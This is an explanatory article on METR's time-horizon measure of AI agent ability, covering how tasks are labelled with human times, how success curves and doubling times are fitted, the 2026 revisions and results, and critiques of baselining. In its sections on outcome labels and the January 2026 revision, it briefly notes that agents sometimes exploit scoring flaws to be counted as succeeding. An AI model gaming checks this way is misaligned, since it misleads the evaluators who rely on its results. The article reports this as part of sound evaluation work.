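# Measuring how long a task AI agents can complete, and how the tasks are labelled

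## What does it mean to measure how long a task an AI agent can do?

The task-completion time horizon measures AI ability as a length of time. Evaluators give an AI system many tasks, record how long each one takes a skilled person, and calculate the task length at which the system's predicted chance of success falls to a set level, usually 50%. A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours has a roughly even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. The best-known measurements come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced METR's method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), crediting the underlying idea to Richard Ngo and related ideas to Joe Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra. Their estimates range from 2 seconds for GPT-2 (2019) to 110 minutes for o3 (2025).

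The figures have since grown a great deal. METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Press coverage of it, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), puts recent models at about a working week. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, both AI researchers and Wall Street investors study the chart of these results for signs that progress is slowing or speeding up. Many of them misread it, usually because they mistake what the hours refer to.

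### Agents, scaffolds and runs

A language model on its own only produces text. To fix a bug in a program, it needs software that executes the commands it writes, feeds back the results and prompts it for the next action. This software is called the scaffold (or "harness"), and a model running in a loop inside a scaffold is an agent. The scaffold also supplies the tools, controls how much of the earlier work stays in the model's input, and determines when the attempt ends. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks, reports that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better scaffold. A time horizon is therefore a property of the model and scaffold together, although charts tend to name only the model.

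A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, evaluators first choose and adjust a scaffold on a small set of development tasks. They then launch six independent runs on each task in a larger test set, for a total of about 1,000 runs. Each run has a limit on time and on the amount of text the model may process. They repeat runs because an agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next.

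### Three meanings of "long"

A long task might be one that takes a person many hours (human time), takes an agent many hours (clock time), or needs many steps. These quantities tend to rise together, but they can differ a lot on any given task.

In munge_data, one of the tasks that Kwa and colleagues used, a programmer writes a Python script that converts data from one format to another, inferring the conversion rules from example files. The task has a human time of 56 minutes. A hypothetical version with more rules to infer might take a skilled programmer two hours. The programmer would guess a rule, write a few lines, run them, compare the output with the examples, look something up and try again, taking perhaps a hundred actions. An agent might read every example file at once, write nearly the whole script in one go, test it, correct two mistakes and stop after 15 actions and 25 minutes.

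The numbers for the two-hour version are invented for illustration. METR does not publish agents' clock times, because they vary greatly with the scaffold and the provider that serves the model. It says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, in large part because they take fewer actions, since they can often write code in one shot and need to look up fewer things. In the example, only the two hours enter the time horizon, so it would not change if a slower provider doubled the agent's clock time to 50 minutes.

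Other research measures tasks by their number of steps, and its vocabulary is confusingly similar. Chen and colleagues define a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions, actions or interactions it requires. They distinguish this from the amount of text a model can attend to at once, and from memory that persists between steps or sessions. Under their definition, a "long-horizon" task has many steps, however long it takes a person.

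Task length could be measured in steps, since every step gives an agent another chance to go wrong. David Rein, a METR researcher interviewed in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, said that the number of actions is one intuition for what the measure is meant to capture. He would expect it to correlate with human time, but said it is probably harder to estimate. One reason may be that the count depends on who is working and with which tools. In the data-conversion example, a person who makes thirty small edits and an agent that writes the whole file at once have done the same work.

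### Why evaluators chose human time

People usually track AI progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks on which each model gets a score. As models improve, their scores approach the maximum and the benchmark saturates, meaning that it can no longer separate one strong model from another. Someone then builds a harder benchmark, but its scores can't be compared with the old ones. For example, a model that scores 95% on an old reading test and 30% on a new programming test has not become worse at anything. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that a long-term trend line can't be drawn from such scores. Kwa and colleagues add that benchmark builders often select tasks because current models fail them, which biases any comparison with people.

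Tasks of different difficulty can be compared by how long they take people. No single benchmark was both easy enough to measure GPT-2 and hard enough to challenge the models of 2025, so Kwa and colleagues pooled three sets: 66 single-step tasks that take people 1 to 30 seconds, 97 software tasks that take 1 minute to 30 hours, and 7 machine-learning research tasks that take 8 hours each. One of the shortest tasks, picking out the shell script from a list of four file names, takes 3 seconds. One of the longer tasks, writing custom graphics-chip code to make a tool for testing trading strategies 30 times faster, takes 8 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) uses this scale to compare GPT-3.5, at about 30 seconds, with GPT-5, at about 3 hours.

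This works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI, which they generally are. Kwa and colleagues found that the average success rate across models falls steadily as the logarithm of human time rises, and that human time accounts for about 80% of the variation in success rates. But Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI developers than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. In some collections of tasks, the relation may not exist. In a list of limitations published in January, METR (2026) notes that OpenAI found no correlation between the price of a job and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming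 jobs. Price should be a decent proxy for hours of work, and METR does not explain the result in its list.

Daniel Filan, who hosted the interview with Rein, raised a more basic objection. Multiplying 67 by 34 by hand takes a couple of minutes. Solving a simple differential equation may take about as long for someone who knows how, yet it is in some sense the harder problem. Rein replied that METR wants to factor out expertise, because models can already answer mathematics olympiad questions that very few people can, but still fail at errands only slightly harder than booking a flight. The hope, he said cautiously on AXRP, is that the time a reasonably expert person needs comes closer to measuring something like agency. His reply seems fair for a measure of sustained work, but it means that human time does not measure difficulty in general.

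### The two labels behind every data point

Each run contributes a time label and an outcome label to the calculation. The time label is the human time recorded for the task. For most of its tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to make timed attempts and averages the times of those who succeed. For the rest, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks. The outcome label records whether the run succeeded or failed. METR's tasks are scored automatically, and when the score is a number rather than a pass or fail, the evaluators set a threshold meant to represent human performance.

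If the time label on a two-hour task is four hours, an agent that passes gets credit for longer work than it has done. If the outcome label is "success" for a run that exploited a flaw in the scoring, the agent appears able to do a task it never did. A scoring program that rejects correct work makes the agent look weaker than it is.

Both kinds of error occur in practice. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for cheating in its runs, and several human reviewers then examine the flagged runs and correct the scores. For errors in task times, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time, which is the calendar time it takes for the best models' time horizon to double, changed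 by less than 10% in every variation of that analysis.

### What counts as one long task

METR defines a task as a coherent, self-contained unit of work that nobody could trivially split into independent pieces. If an agent solves 1,000 mathematics problems in a row, each of which takes a person an hour, METR counts this as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task. Searching for a few facts in ten million words of text doesn't meet the definition either, because many people, or many copies of a model, could each search a portion at the same time. METR's typical example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

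Without this rule, anyone could create a task of any length by combining short ones, and the results would be hard to interpret. Suppose a task consists of 1,000 one-hour problems, and an agent has a 99% chance of solving each one. If its errors were independent, it would solve all of them only about once in 23,000 attempts. It would almost always fail the combined task, even though it would solve 990 of the problems on average.

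METR says the time horizon measures "serial human labor", work in which later parts depend on earlier ones. Deciding what counts takes some judgement, because most large projects contain pieces that separate people could handle, and the definition depends heavily on how one reads the word "trivially". The definition becomes harder to apply as tasks grow. People usually collaborate on work that takes months, whereas METR notes in its list that all the tasks in its suite are self-contained. A three-year time horizon could mean three years of work with regular feedback from a manager, or with none. METR concedes in the list that there is no right answer, since the suite had no tasks involving repeated exchanges with a person.

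A time horizon also depends on the tasks used to estimate it. When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, it acknowledged that the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and that the quantity it was estimating had therefore changed slightly too (METR, 2026).

### Common misreadings

An AI's time horizon is the length of task it has even odds of completing, measured by how long the task takes a human. The most frequent mistake is to read it as the time an AI can work alone. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, said the METR chart tracks how long AI systems can "stay on task" before they make mistakes, a reading METR rejects at the start of its list of limitations. The two quantities can differ widely. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports Anthropic's statement that by late 2025 Claude could work on its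 own for more than 30 hours, building an entire workplace chat application. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, from the same period, was 4 hours 49 minutes. These figures do not conflict, because the first is clock time and the second is human task time, but neither shows how long it would be wise for an employer to leave an agent unsupervised.

The estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes is also less exact than it looks. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and the METR researcher who compiled the list wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. With this much uncertainty, a 10% gap between two models on the chart means very little.

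An agent that succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length may always succeed on some of them and always fail on others. METR found that an agent built on GPT-5, with a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar in any case, because the main weakness of these systems is reliability. Kwa and colleagues' results partly support his objection. They found time horizons at 80% success to be four to six times shorter than at 50%, so an eight-hour time horizon would shrink to between 80 minutes and two hours. METR puts the required success rate at 98% or more for work where reliability is critical and errors are hard to spot.

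An eight-hour time horizon does not mean that an agent can take over a day's job. Reliability is one reason. Another is that the human times come from people new to the project, such as freelance contractors, and an experienced employee works much faster. When Kwa and colleagues tested a small set of real issues from METR's code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers. At that ratio, eight hours of a contractor's work would take a maintainer between about 27 minutes and 1 hour 36 minutes.

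The results also come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by sight. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic checks, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. METR has begun to address this gap. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the November update added more open-ended tasks, including one in which models designed new AI evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

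A doubled time horizon also does not double the share of work that people can hand over. METR argues that an agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take more human labour. Tests on actual office work are consistent with this. The research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capability, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

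## How is a time horizon calculated, and what are the current results?

The calculation starts from a long list of runs, each with a time label and an outcome label. Kwa and colleagues devised the procedure that turns this list into a time horizon and applied it to 12 leading models and four slightly weaker ones released between 2019 and 2025. METR kept the procedure when it revised its tasks in January 2026, so most of the later figures also come from the steps below.

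### The three task suites

The 170 tasks that Kwa and colleagues pooled come from three suites called SWAA, HCAST and RE-Bench.

Software Atomic Actions (SWAA) is a set of 66 single-step tasks that test small pieces of a programmer's knowledge and each take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. METR wrote them so that models from before 2023 would have tasks they could sometimes get right.

HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplies most of the rest, with 97 tasks ranging from 1 minute to 30 hours. In wikipedia_research, a one-minute task, the agent looks up simple facts on Wikipedia. In oxdna_simple, a nine-minute task, it finds and fixes a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. Kwa and colleagues counted a few tasks from elsewhere as HCAST tasks, including one from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and five in which the agent must write code that holds up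 against an adversary.

RE-Bench is the smallest suite, with seven research engineering problems in machine learning. All seven have a fixed human time of eight hours.

According to Kwa and colleagues, a ten-minute task can be the easiest meaningful step of a real software project, such as configuring a common package. They estimate that the shortest tasks a client might pay for separately take around an hour, and they describe eight-hour tasks as valuable projects.

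The suites have no tasks between 30 seconds and 1 minute long, and success rates jump at that gap instead of changing smoothly. This is probably because SWAA and HCAST tasks differ in structure, not just in length: an SWAA task is a single step, while an HCAST task usually takes many. The jump matters little for a model with a time horizon of several hours, but a good deal for one with a time horizon near a minute.

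### From runs to weighted successes

Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times on every task, and METR now uses six runs. In theory the whole set could finish in about a day, but METR says an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks because the infrastructure breaks, some tasks need repair and reviewers must examine suspicious runs.

Every run is then counted as a success or a failure. Many tasks already have only these two outcomes. To succeed on an HCAST task with a numerical score, the agent must reach the target score the human baseliners were trying to reach. On RE-Bench, it must match the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

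A model's average success rate depends on the mix of tasks. Kwa and colleagues report that the newest models in their study completed about half of all the tasks, but if METR added 100 easy ones, every model's average would rise even though no model had improved. A time horizon depends less on the mix because its calculation accounts for how long each task is.

Many tasks belong to families of variations on one problem, and an agent that can solve one task in a family can often solve the others. If every task counted equally, a large family could dominate the result. Kwa and colleagues therefore weight each task by one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. In a family of 16, each task gets a weight of 1/4, so the family counts as much as four unrelated tasks, a compromise between counting it as 16 and counting it as one. The choice is somewhat arbitrary, but they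 found that the growth trend hardly changed under other weightings.

### The success curve

The next step is to fit a curve to each agent's results, giving its chance of success on a task of any length:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the human time of the task and h is the agent's 50% time horizon, in the same unit. The number b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. h is the 50% time horizon because when t equals h, t/h is 1 and p is one half, whatever the value of b.

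This is a logistic curve. Kwa and colleagues write it as the logistic function of b × (log h − log t). The logistic function converts any number x into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and substituting their expression for x gives the formula above if the logarithms are natural. Because the formula uses logarithms, the odds of success depend on the ratio of h to t rather than the difference between them. Doubling a task's length from 5 minutes to 10 therefore reduces the odds by the same factor as doubling it from 5 hours to 10.

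METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which announced the method, observed that agents often seem to have the skills for each step but struggle more with stringing many steps together. This is a practical reason to expect the curve to fall. The assumption that all models find roughly the same tasks difficult also holds up fairly well, since Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between the tasks that different models can complete.

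Suppose an agent has a time horizon of 120 minutes and b is 1. On a 30-minute task, t/h is 1/4, so its chance of success is 1/(1 + 1/4), or 80%. On a 240-minute task, t/h is 2 and the chance is 1/3, or 33%. On a 480-minute task, the chance is 1/5, or 20%. When b is 1, doubling the length of the task halves the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). The odds are 4 to 1 at 30 minutes, even at 120, 1 to 2 at 240 and 1 to 4 at 480.

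A smaller b makes the curve flatter. The table compares b = 1 with b = 0.8 for the same time horizon of 120 minutes.

| Human time of task | Chance of success, b = 1 | Chance of success, b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 89% | 84% |
| 30 minutes | 80% | 75% |
| 60 minutes | 67% | 64% |
| 120 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 240 minutes | 33% | 36% |
| 480 minutes | 20% | 25% |

Both agents would appear at the same height on METR's chart, even though the second is less reliable on short tasks and a little better on long ones.

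A program searches for the values of h and b that make the recorded successes and failures most probable. For example, if h is 120 minutes and b is 1, the curve gives a 68% chance of success on munge_data, the 56-minute data-conversion task, so the agent should pass five or six of its eight runs. If it passes only two, a lower h would fit that result better, though the results on other tasks may outweigh it.

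The search also includes regularisation, a penalty on extreme values that stops the curve from following chance patterns in the data too closely. METR made a mistake in this step and corrected it in March 2026. According to METR (2026), the correction lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and those of earlier models by less.

The approach resembles item-response theory, a family of statistical models that testing organisations use to estimate test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together, except that Kwa and colleagues use the human time as a task's difficulty instead of estimating difficulty from how agents perform. This gives the result in minutes or hours, which people understand, rather than as an abstract score. However, a task that takes people a long time counts as hard even if it is easy for AI. Kwa and colleagues also assume that difficulty rises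 linearly with the logarithm of human time, an assumption that Fithian relaxes in his reanalysis.

### Reading the curve at 50% or 80%

Rearranging the fitted curve's formula gives the time horizon at any success rate p as h × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/b). At 80%, (1 − p)/p is 1/4, so the agent with h = 120 and b = 1 has an 80% time horizon of 30 minutes. With b = 0.8, the 80% time horizon falls to about 21 minutes, while the 50% time horizon stays at 120 minutes.

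Measured 80% time horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% ones. A ratio of four corresponds to b = 1, and a ratio of six to b of about 0.77, so the curves in the worked example are typical of real models.

The 80% time horizon comes from the same fitted curve as the 50% one, so it isn't an independent measurement. With only two numbers to adjust, the program can't fit the top of the curve separately from the bottom. METR points out that an agent that improves on long tasks can therefore end up with a shorter 80% time horizon. For example, a new version of an agent might do no better on short tasks but pass many more of the eight-hour ones, changing the best-fitting curve from h = 120 and b = 1 to h = 180 and b = 0.6. Its 50% time horizon would rise from two hours to three, but its 80% time horizon would drop from 30 minutes to 18, even though it is no worse at anything. METR says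 that a more flexible curve would be better, and explains that it treated the 80% figure as something of an afterthought and wanted a method that was easy to understand.

Time horizons at higher success rates would be more useful to many employers, but the formula's estimates there are very unreliable. At 99%, the example agent's time horizon would be 73 seconds with a slope of b = 1 and 23 seconds with b = 0.8, so a small change in the slope changes the estimate by a factor of three. METR says it would need many more tasks to measure this horizon properly, and very short ones, for which reliable human times are harder to get. A handful of broken tasks could also ruin the estimate, since an agent that fails 1 task in 50 because of faulty scoring can never reach 99%.

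### Confidence intervals

METR could have used a different sample of tasks, which would have given a different time horizon. To estimate how different, Kwa and colleagues use a bootstrap, which creates many simulated samples by drawing from the tasks METR did use.

A program calculates the confidence interval by resampling the data at three levels. It first draws task families at random with replacement, so some families appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks within each family and runs within each task in the same way, and fits the curve again to the resulting data. After 10,000 rounds, the confidence interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The program draws whole families first because tasks in the same family tend to be easy or hard together. Drawing tasks one by one would count 16 similar tasks as 16 separate pieces of evidence, which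 would make the interval too narrow.

The errors in different models' time horizon estimates are closely correlated. Tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in how hard they are for AI, so a sample with too many easy ones raises every model's estimate but changes the models' relative positions much less. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust the growth rate more than any one model's time horizon. The correlation also makes the intervals a poor guide to whether two models differ, since even when the intervals are wide and overlap, both estimates may be too high or too low together.

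The bootstrap accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of tasks and random variation between runs. It treats each human task time as exact, which ErnestScribbler lists as a shortcoming of the original analysis.

### From time horizons to a doubling time

To measure progress, Kwa and colleagues plot each leading model's time horizon against the model's announcement date. They fit a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon. A straight line on that scale means exponential growth, and the line's slope gives the doubling time.

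The estimated doubling time was 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% time horizons doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days. For several months, "seven months" was the standard summary of the chart, and it still appears in discussions of AI progress. It is now a historical figure for the average pace from 2019 to early 2025.

The data already showed signs that recent growth was faster than this average. The last model in the series, o3, was further above the trend line than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006). When Kwa and colleagues left out the SWAA tasks, they found that growth was about 20% faster between 2023 and 2025 than over the whole period.

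They also examined how agents' behaviour had changed by reading 31 failed runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later model trained to reason at length. GPT-4 repeated an action that had already failed in 12 runs, while o1 did so in 2. But o1 gave up too early in 16 runs, twice as many as GPT-4. The comparison is slightly unfair to o1, because it solved more of the easy tasks and so its failures came from harder ones. Still, the drop in repeated mistakes is large, and an agent that notices when something hasn't worked has a much better chance of finishing a long task.

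### The revision of January 2026

By the end of 2025, the best models could do most of the tasks in the original suite, so METR released a revised suite, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026. It has 228 tasks, up from 170, and 31 of them have a human time of eight hours or more, up from 14. METR added 73 tasks, all from HCAST, removed 15 and changed 53 others. Most of the tasks it removed or changed had confusing instructions, scoring errors or an easy way to cheat. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the human times of the rest.

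METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer available, and some had been too far behind the leaders at release to affect the trend. The table gives seven of the new estimates, in minutes.

| Model | Original suite | Revised suite | Change | 95% interval, revised suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% | 1.6 to 6.9 |
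| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% | 1.6 to 7.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% | 74 to 201 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% | 58 to 170 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% | 170 to 729 |

These are the figures METR published in January, before it corrected its regularisation in March. Most of the new estimates lie inside the old confidence intervals, so no single change is very surprising. But the estimates for older models fell and those for recent models rose, which makes the trend line steeper.

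The additional long tasks also reduced the uncertainty at the upper end of the estimates. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate, though the interval still runs from just under 3 hours to just over 12.

At the same time, METR moved its evaluations from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. To check whether this had caused some of the differences, METR ran five models on the original tasks in both systems. Two of them, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better in Vivaria. The time horizon of o3 was 94 minutes in Vivaria and 78 in Inspect, probably because Vivaria's scaffold happened to suit it. But on the revised suite, o3's time horizons in the two systems were 116 and 119 minutes. METR concluded that the move explained only a small share of the changes, and that most came from the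 new tasks and random variation between runs.

How much the revision changed the doubling time depends on the period:

| Models included | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, revised suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row is less reassuring than it looks because METR could not run GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the new tasks and reused their old estimates. Those three unchanged points at the far left of the chart do a lot to keep the trend line from changing. In the rows below, which use only re-estimated models for the revised suite, the doubling time fell by about a fifth.

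The choice of starting year affects the measured growth rate even more than the choice of suite. Doubling every 196 days multiplies the time horizon by 3.6 in a year, doubling every 131 days multiplies it by 7, and doubling every 89 days multiplies it by 17. All three rates came from the same organisation in the same month, and each fairly describes its own period. The shorter periods are a better guide to the present, but they include fewer models. The choice of starting year also explains why press reports disagree. Newsroom America says that METR's original chart showed a doubling every four months. That figure matches the trend since 2023 on the revised suite, whereas METR announced a doubling every seven months in March 2025.

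### Results in 2026

The leading estimates rose quickly in the first months of 2026. Lee reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. That was twice the estimate for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which was two months older. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* puts that model's time horizon at roughly 16 hours, the upper limit of what the tasks could measure.

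On the day METR added that model to its chart, it attached a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. The formula estimates the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, which requires tasks on both sides of that point, including a good number that the agent fails. If an agent passes nearly every task, the data would look much the same whether its time horizon was 20 hours or 60.

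The chart also omits some of the best models. METR publishes estimates only for public models, skips some releases because it lacks capacity, and may take a long time to evaluate others. After the May update, it still had no estimate for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

METR responded to the shortage of hard tasks on 20 November 2026 with the update by Kinniment and colleagues, which covers public models and focuses on abilities relevant to AI research. The update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. According to Newsroom America, which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but the models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding. In one of the new tasks, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

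Faisal's press coverage of the update puts the time horizon of recent models at about a working week. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a time horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes on the revised suite, or somewhat less after the March correction. If a working week is 40 hours, the increase is about three doublings. Three doublings in a year is one every four months, which is close to the trend since 2023 and much faster than the seven-month doubling time in the original study. This estimate is crude because the two figures come from different tasks and "about a week" is a round number.

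The gap between the old trend and the new results is nevertheless too large for rounding to explain. If the time horizon had kept doubling every 207 days from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025, it would have reached only about 13 hours by November 2026. Kwa and colleagues extended their trend and projected that the time horizon would reach one month, which they define as 167 working hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. That is about two doublings from 40 hours, so at one doubling every four months, models would reach it in the summer of 2027.

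## How do evaluators find out how long a task takes a person?

Projections like this depend on the time labels. METR gets most of its labels by paying people to do the tasks and timing them, which it calls baselining. The people are called baseliners, and each timed attempt is a baseline. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 baselines, totaling 2,529 hours of work.

### What a baseliner does

For a task such as munge_data, the data-conversion problem, METR generally gives a baseliner the same written instructions and tools as an agent. Fithian describes the shared set-up as instructions, a field for the answer and a program that scores the answer. The baseliner reads the example files, works out the conversion rules, writes the script and submits it. METR asks baseliners to finish as quickly as possible.

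METR hires contractors skilled in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Those who attempt the software tasks have more experience than the others.

The scoring program scores people and agents by the same standard, and METR counts a baseliner's time only if the attempt passes. When the score is a number, the baseliner has a target to reach. In cuda_backtesting, the trading-tool task, the target is to make the tool 30 times faster. If someone spent a full working day on it and made the tool only 25 times faster, METR would not count that day toward the label.

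People often fail the longer tasks. Kwa and colleagues had 558 baselines for HCAST and RE-Bench, of which 286 succeeded, compared with 236 of 249 for the very short SWAA tasks.

### From four attempts to one number

METR combines the successful times with a geometric mean, which multiplies the n times and takes the nth root. Suppose four people try munge_data. Three succeed, after 28, 56 and 112 minutes, and the fourth gives up after 150. (These times are invented to match the task's real label of 56 minutes.) METR would leave out the fourth person and multiply the three successful times, which gives 175,616. The cube root of that is 56, so the label is 56 minutes.

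The ordinary average of the three times is 65 minutes. A geometric mean suits the success curve better, because the curve uses the logarithm of human time and a geometric mean is calculated by averaging logarithms. The geometric mean is also less sensitive to one slow worker. If the slowest of the three had taken 224 minutes instead of 112, the geometric mean would have risen from 56 to 71 minutes, and the ordinary average from 65 to 103.

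Leaving out the failed attempt affects the label more than the choice of average does. The fourth person had spent 150 minutes and would have needed longer to finish the task, if they could have done it at all. Counting that attempt as 150 minutes, the least it could have taken, would raise the label from 56 to 72 minutes. The label describes only the people who finished, and they are likely to be the quicker ones. An employer who hired all four would have paid for 346 minutes of work and received three finished scripts. That is 115 minutes per script, about twice the label.

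There is no obvious way to include failed attempts in the time estimates. Someone who gives up after 150 minutes is probably slower than the rest, but someone who submits a script with one small mistake after 30 minutes may be fast and careless. It would be wrong to treat both as slow workers or to ignore them. ErnestScribbler estimates that accounting for failed attempts raises time horizons by 28% to 47%.

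The effect is probably larger for harder tasks, because fewer people succeed at them and the label reflects only those who do. If only one of the four people succeeds at a hard task, its label is the time of the person who was best at it. Hard tasks tend to be long, so the labels of long tasks may be too short by a larger factor than those of short tasks.

### HCAST fixes the target, RE-Bench fixes the time

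In HCAST, the standard for success stays the same and the time varies from person to person. RE-Bench instead gives everyone about eight hours to work on an open-ended research problem. A scoring program measures how far they get, and their average score becomes the standard for agents.

Suppose five people each spend eight hours on a problem and score 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. The average is 0.5, so an agent that scores 0.5 gets credit for an eight-hour task. Weak attempts still count, since the person who scored 0.2 lowers the average. A baseliner of ordinary ability would miss the threshold about half the time, whereas an HCAST label comes only from people who reached the target. An eight-hour label from RE-Bench and one from HCAST therefore refer to somewhat different achievements. Because RE-Bench gives all seven tasks the same length, they cannot show whether agents find longer research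 problems harder.

The two suites may also differ in the help people had. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies METR's approach to a different set of machine-learning tasks, notes that RE-Bench baseliners could use language models. Such help makes people faster, which shortens the time horizon for the same agent. RE-Bench fixes the time, so the help would instead raise people's scores and make the threshold harder to reach. The WeirdML times are a language model's estimates of how long a median AI researcher would take without AI.

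A person's unaided time may become harder to measure. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) observes that many developers now have AI agents working on several tasks at once, which complicates measuring the time per task. METR wrote this about its studies of how much AI speeds developers up, but baselining faces the same difficulty. If someone supervises three agents on three tasks for two hours, it is unclear whether each task took two hours or 40 minutes. Evaluators can ask baseliners to work without AI, but fewer and fewer programmers are used to working that way.

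### Whose time should count?

The time a task takes depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues conclude that time horizons can differ by a large factor depending on whose times are used as the human baseline. Their clearest evidence is that contractors were much slower than the regular maintainers on issues from METR's own code.

Context probably explains most of that gap. A contractor has to find out which file contains the fault and why somebody wrote the code that way, which a maintainer already knows. METR tries to reduce the difference by making its tasks self-contained, but it still thinks its labels probably overestimate how long an expert takes, because people who do equivalent work in their daily jobs know far more about it.

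A strong reason to time contractors is that they are new to the project, as an agent is. On METR's own issues, agents did worse than the maintainers' times would predict, but about as well as the contractors' times would. Contractor times therefore seem to predict better whether an agent will succeed. A company that wants to know how much of an experienced employee's day an agent could take over needs to know how long the tasks take that employee, and METR's labels do not provide this.

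Expertise is also narrower than a job title suggests. A skilled software engineer with five years' experience writing graphics-chip code might finish cuda_backtesting in an afternoon, while an equally skilled and experienced web developer might spend the first day reading documentation. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* looked for features that make some tasks unusually easy or hard for AI. It found the results quite sensitive to baselining and questioned who counts as an expert.

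If every label were twice as long as it should be, every time horizon would be too, but the doubling time would not change. Label errors could distort the growth rate only if they varied with task length. ErnestScribbler suggests this could have happened if METR gave its harder tasks to its stronger baseliners. A task that would take a typical baseliner ten hours might then be labelled as five hours, while the labels of short tasks would be about right. Recent models, whose time horizons fall among the long tasks, would look weaker than they are, and real growth would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this with the public data and has asked METR for the information needed.

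### The objection that METR timed its own circle

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the human times are too few and too biased to support conclusions about software engineers in general. He cites the paper that introduced HCAST, which says that METR recruited the 140 baseliners mainly through its employees' professional network. They typically had more than three years of experience or a degree from a top-100 university, and they made 563 attempts, or about four each. Witkin calculates that the original study had about three successful baselines per HCAST task, many of them by the same people, and calls generalising from such a sample "unscientific in the extreme".

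His count is slightly low. He divides 286 successes by 97 HCAST tasks, but 21 of those tasks had only a researcher's estimate, and some of the successes came from RE-Bench. Across the roughly 82 longer tasks that METR did time, the average is about three and a half successes per task, which is still very few for any one label. If people typically differ by a factor of 2.3, as ErnestScribbler's analysis implies, the geometric mean of three times would typically be off by a factor of about 1.6. A task labelled one hour could easily be a 40-minute or 90-minute task.

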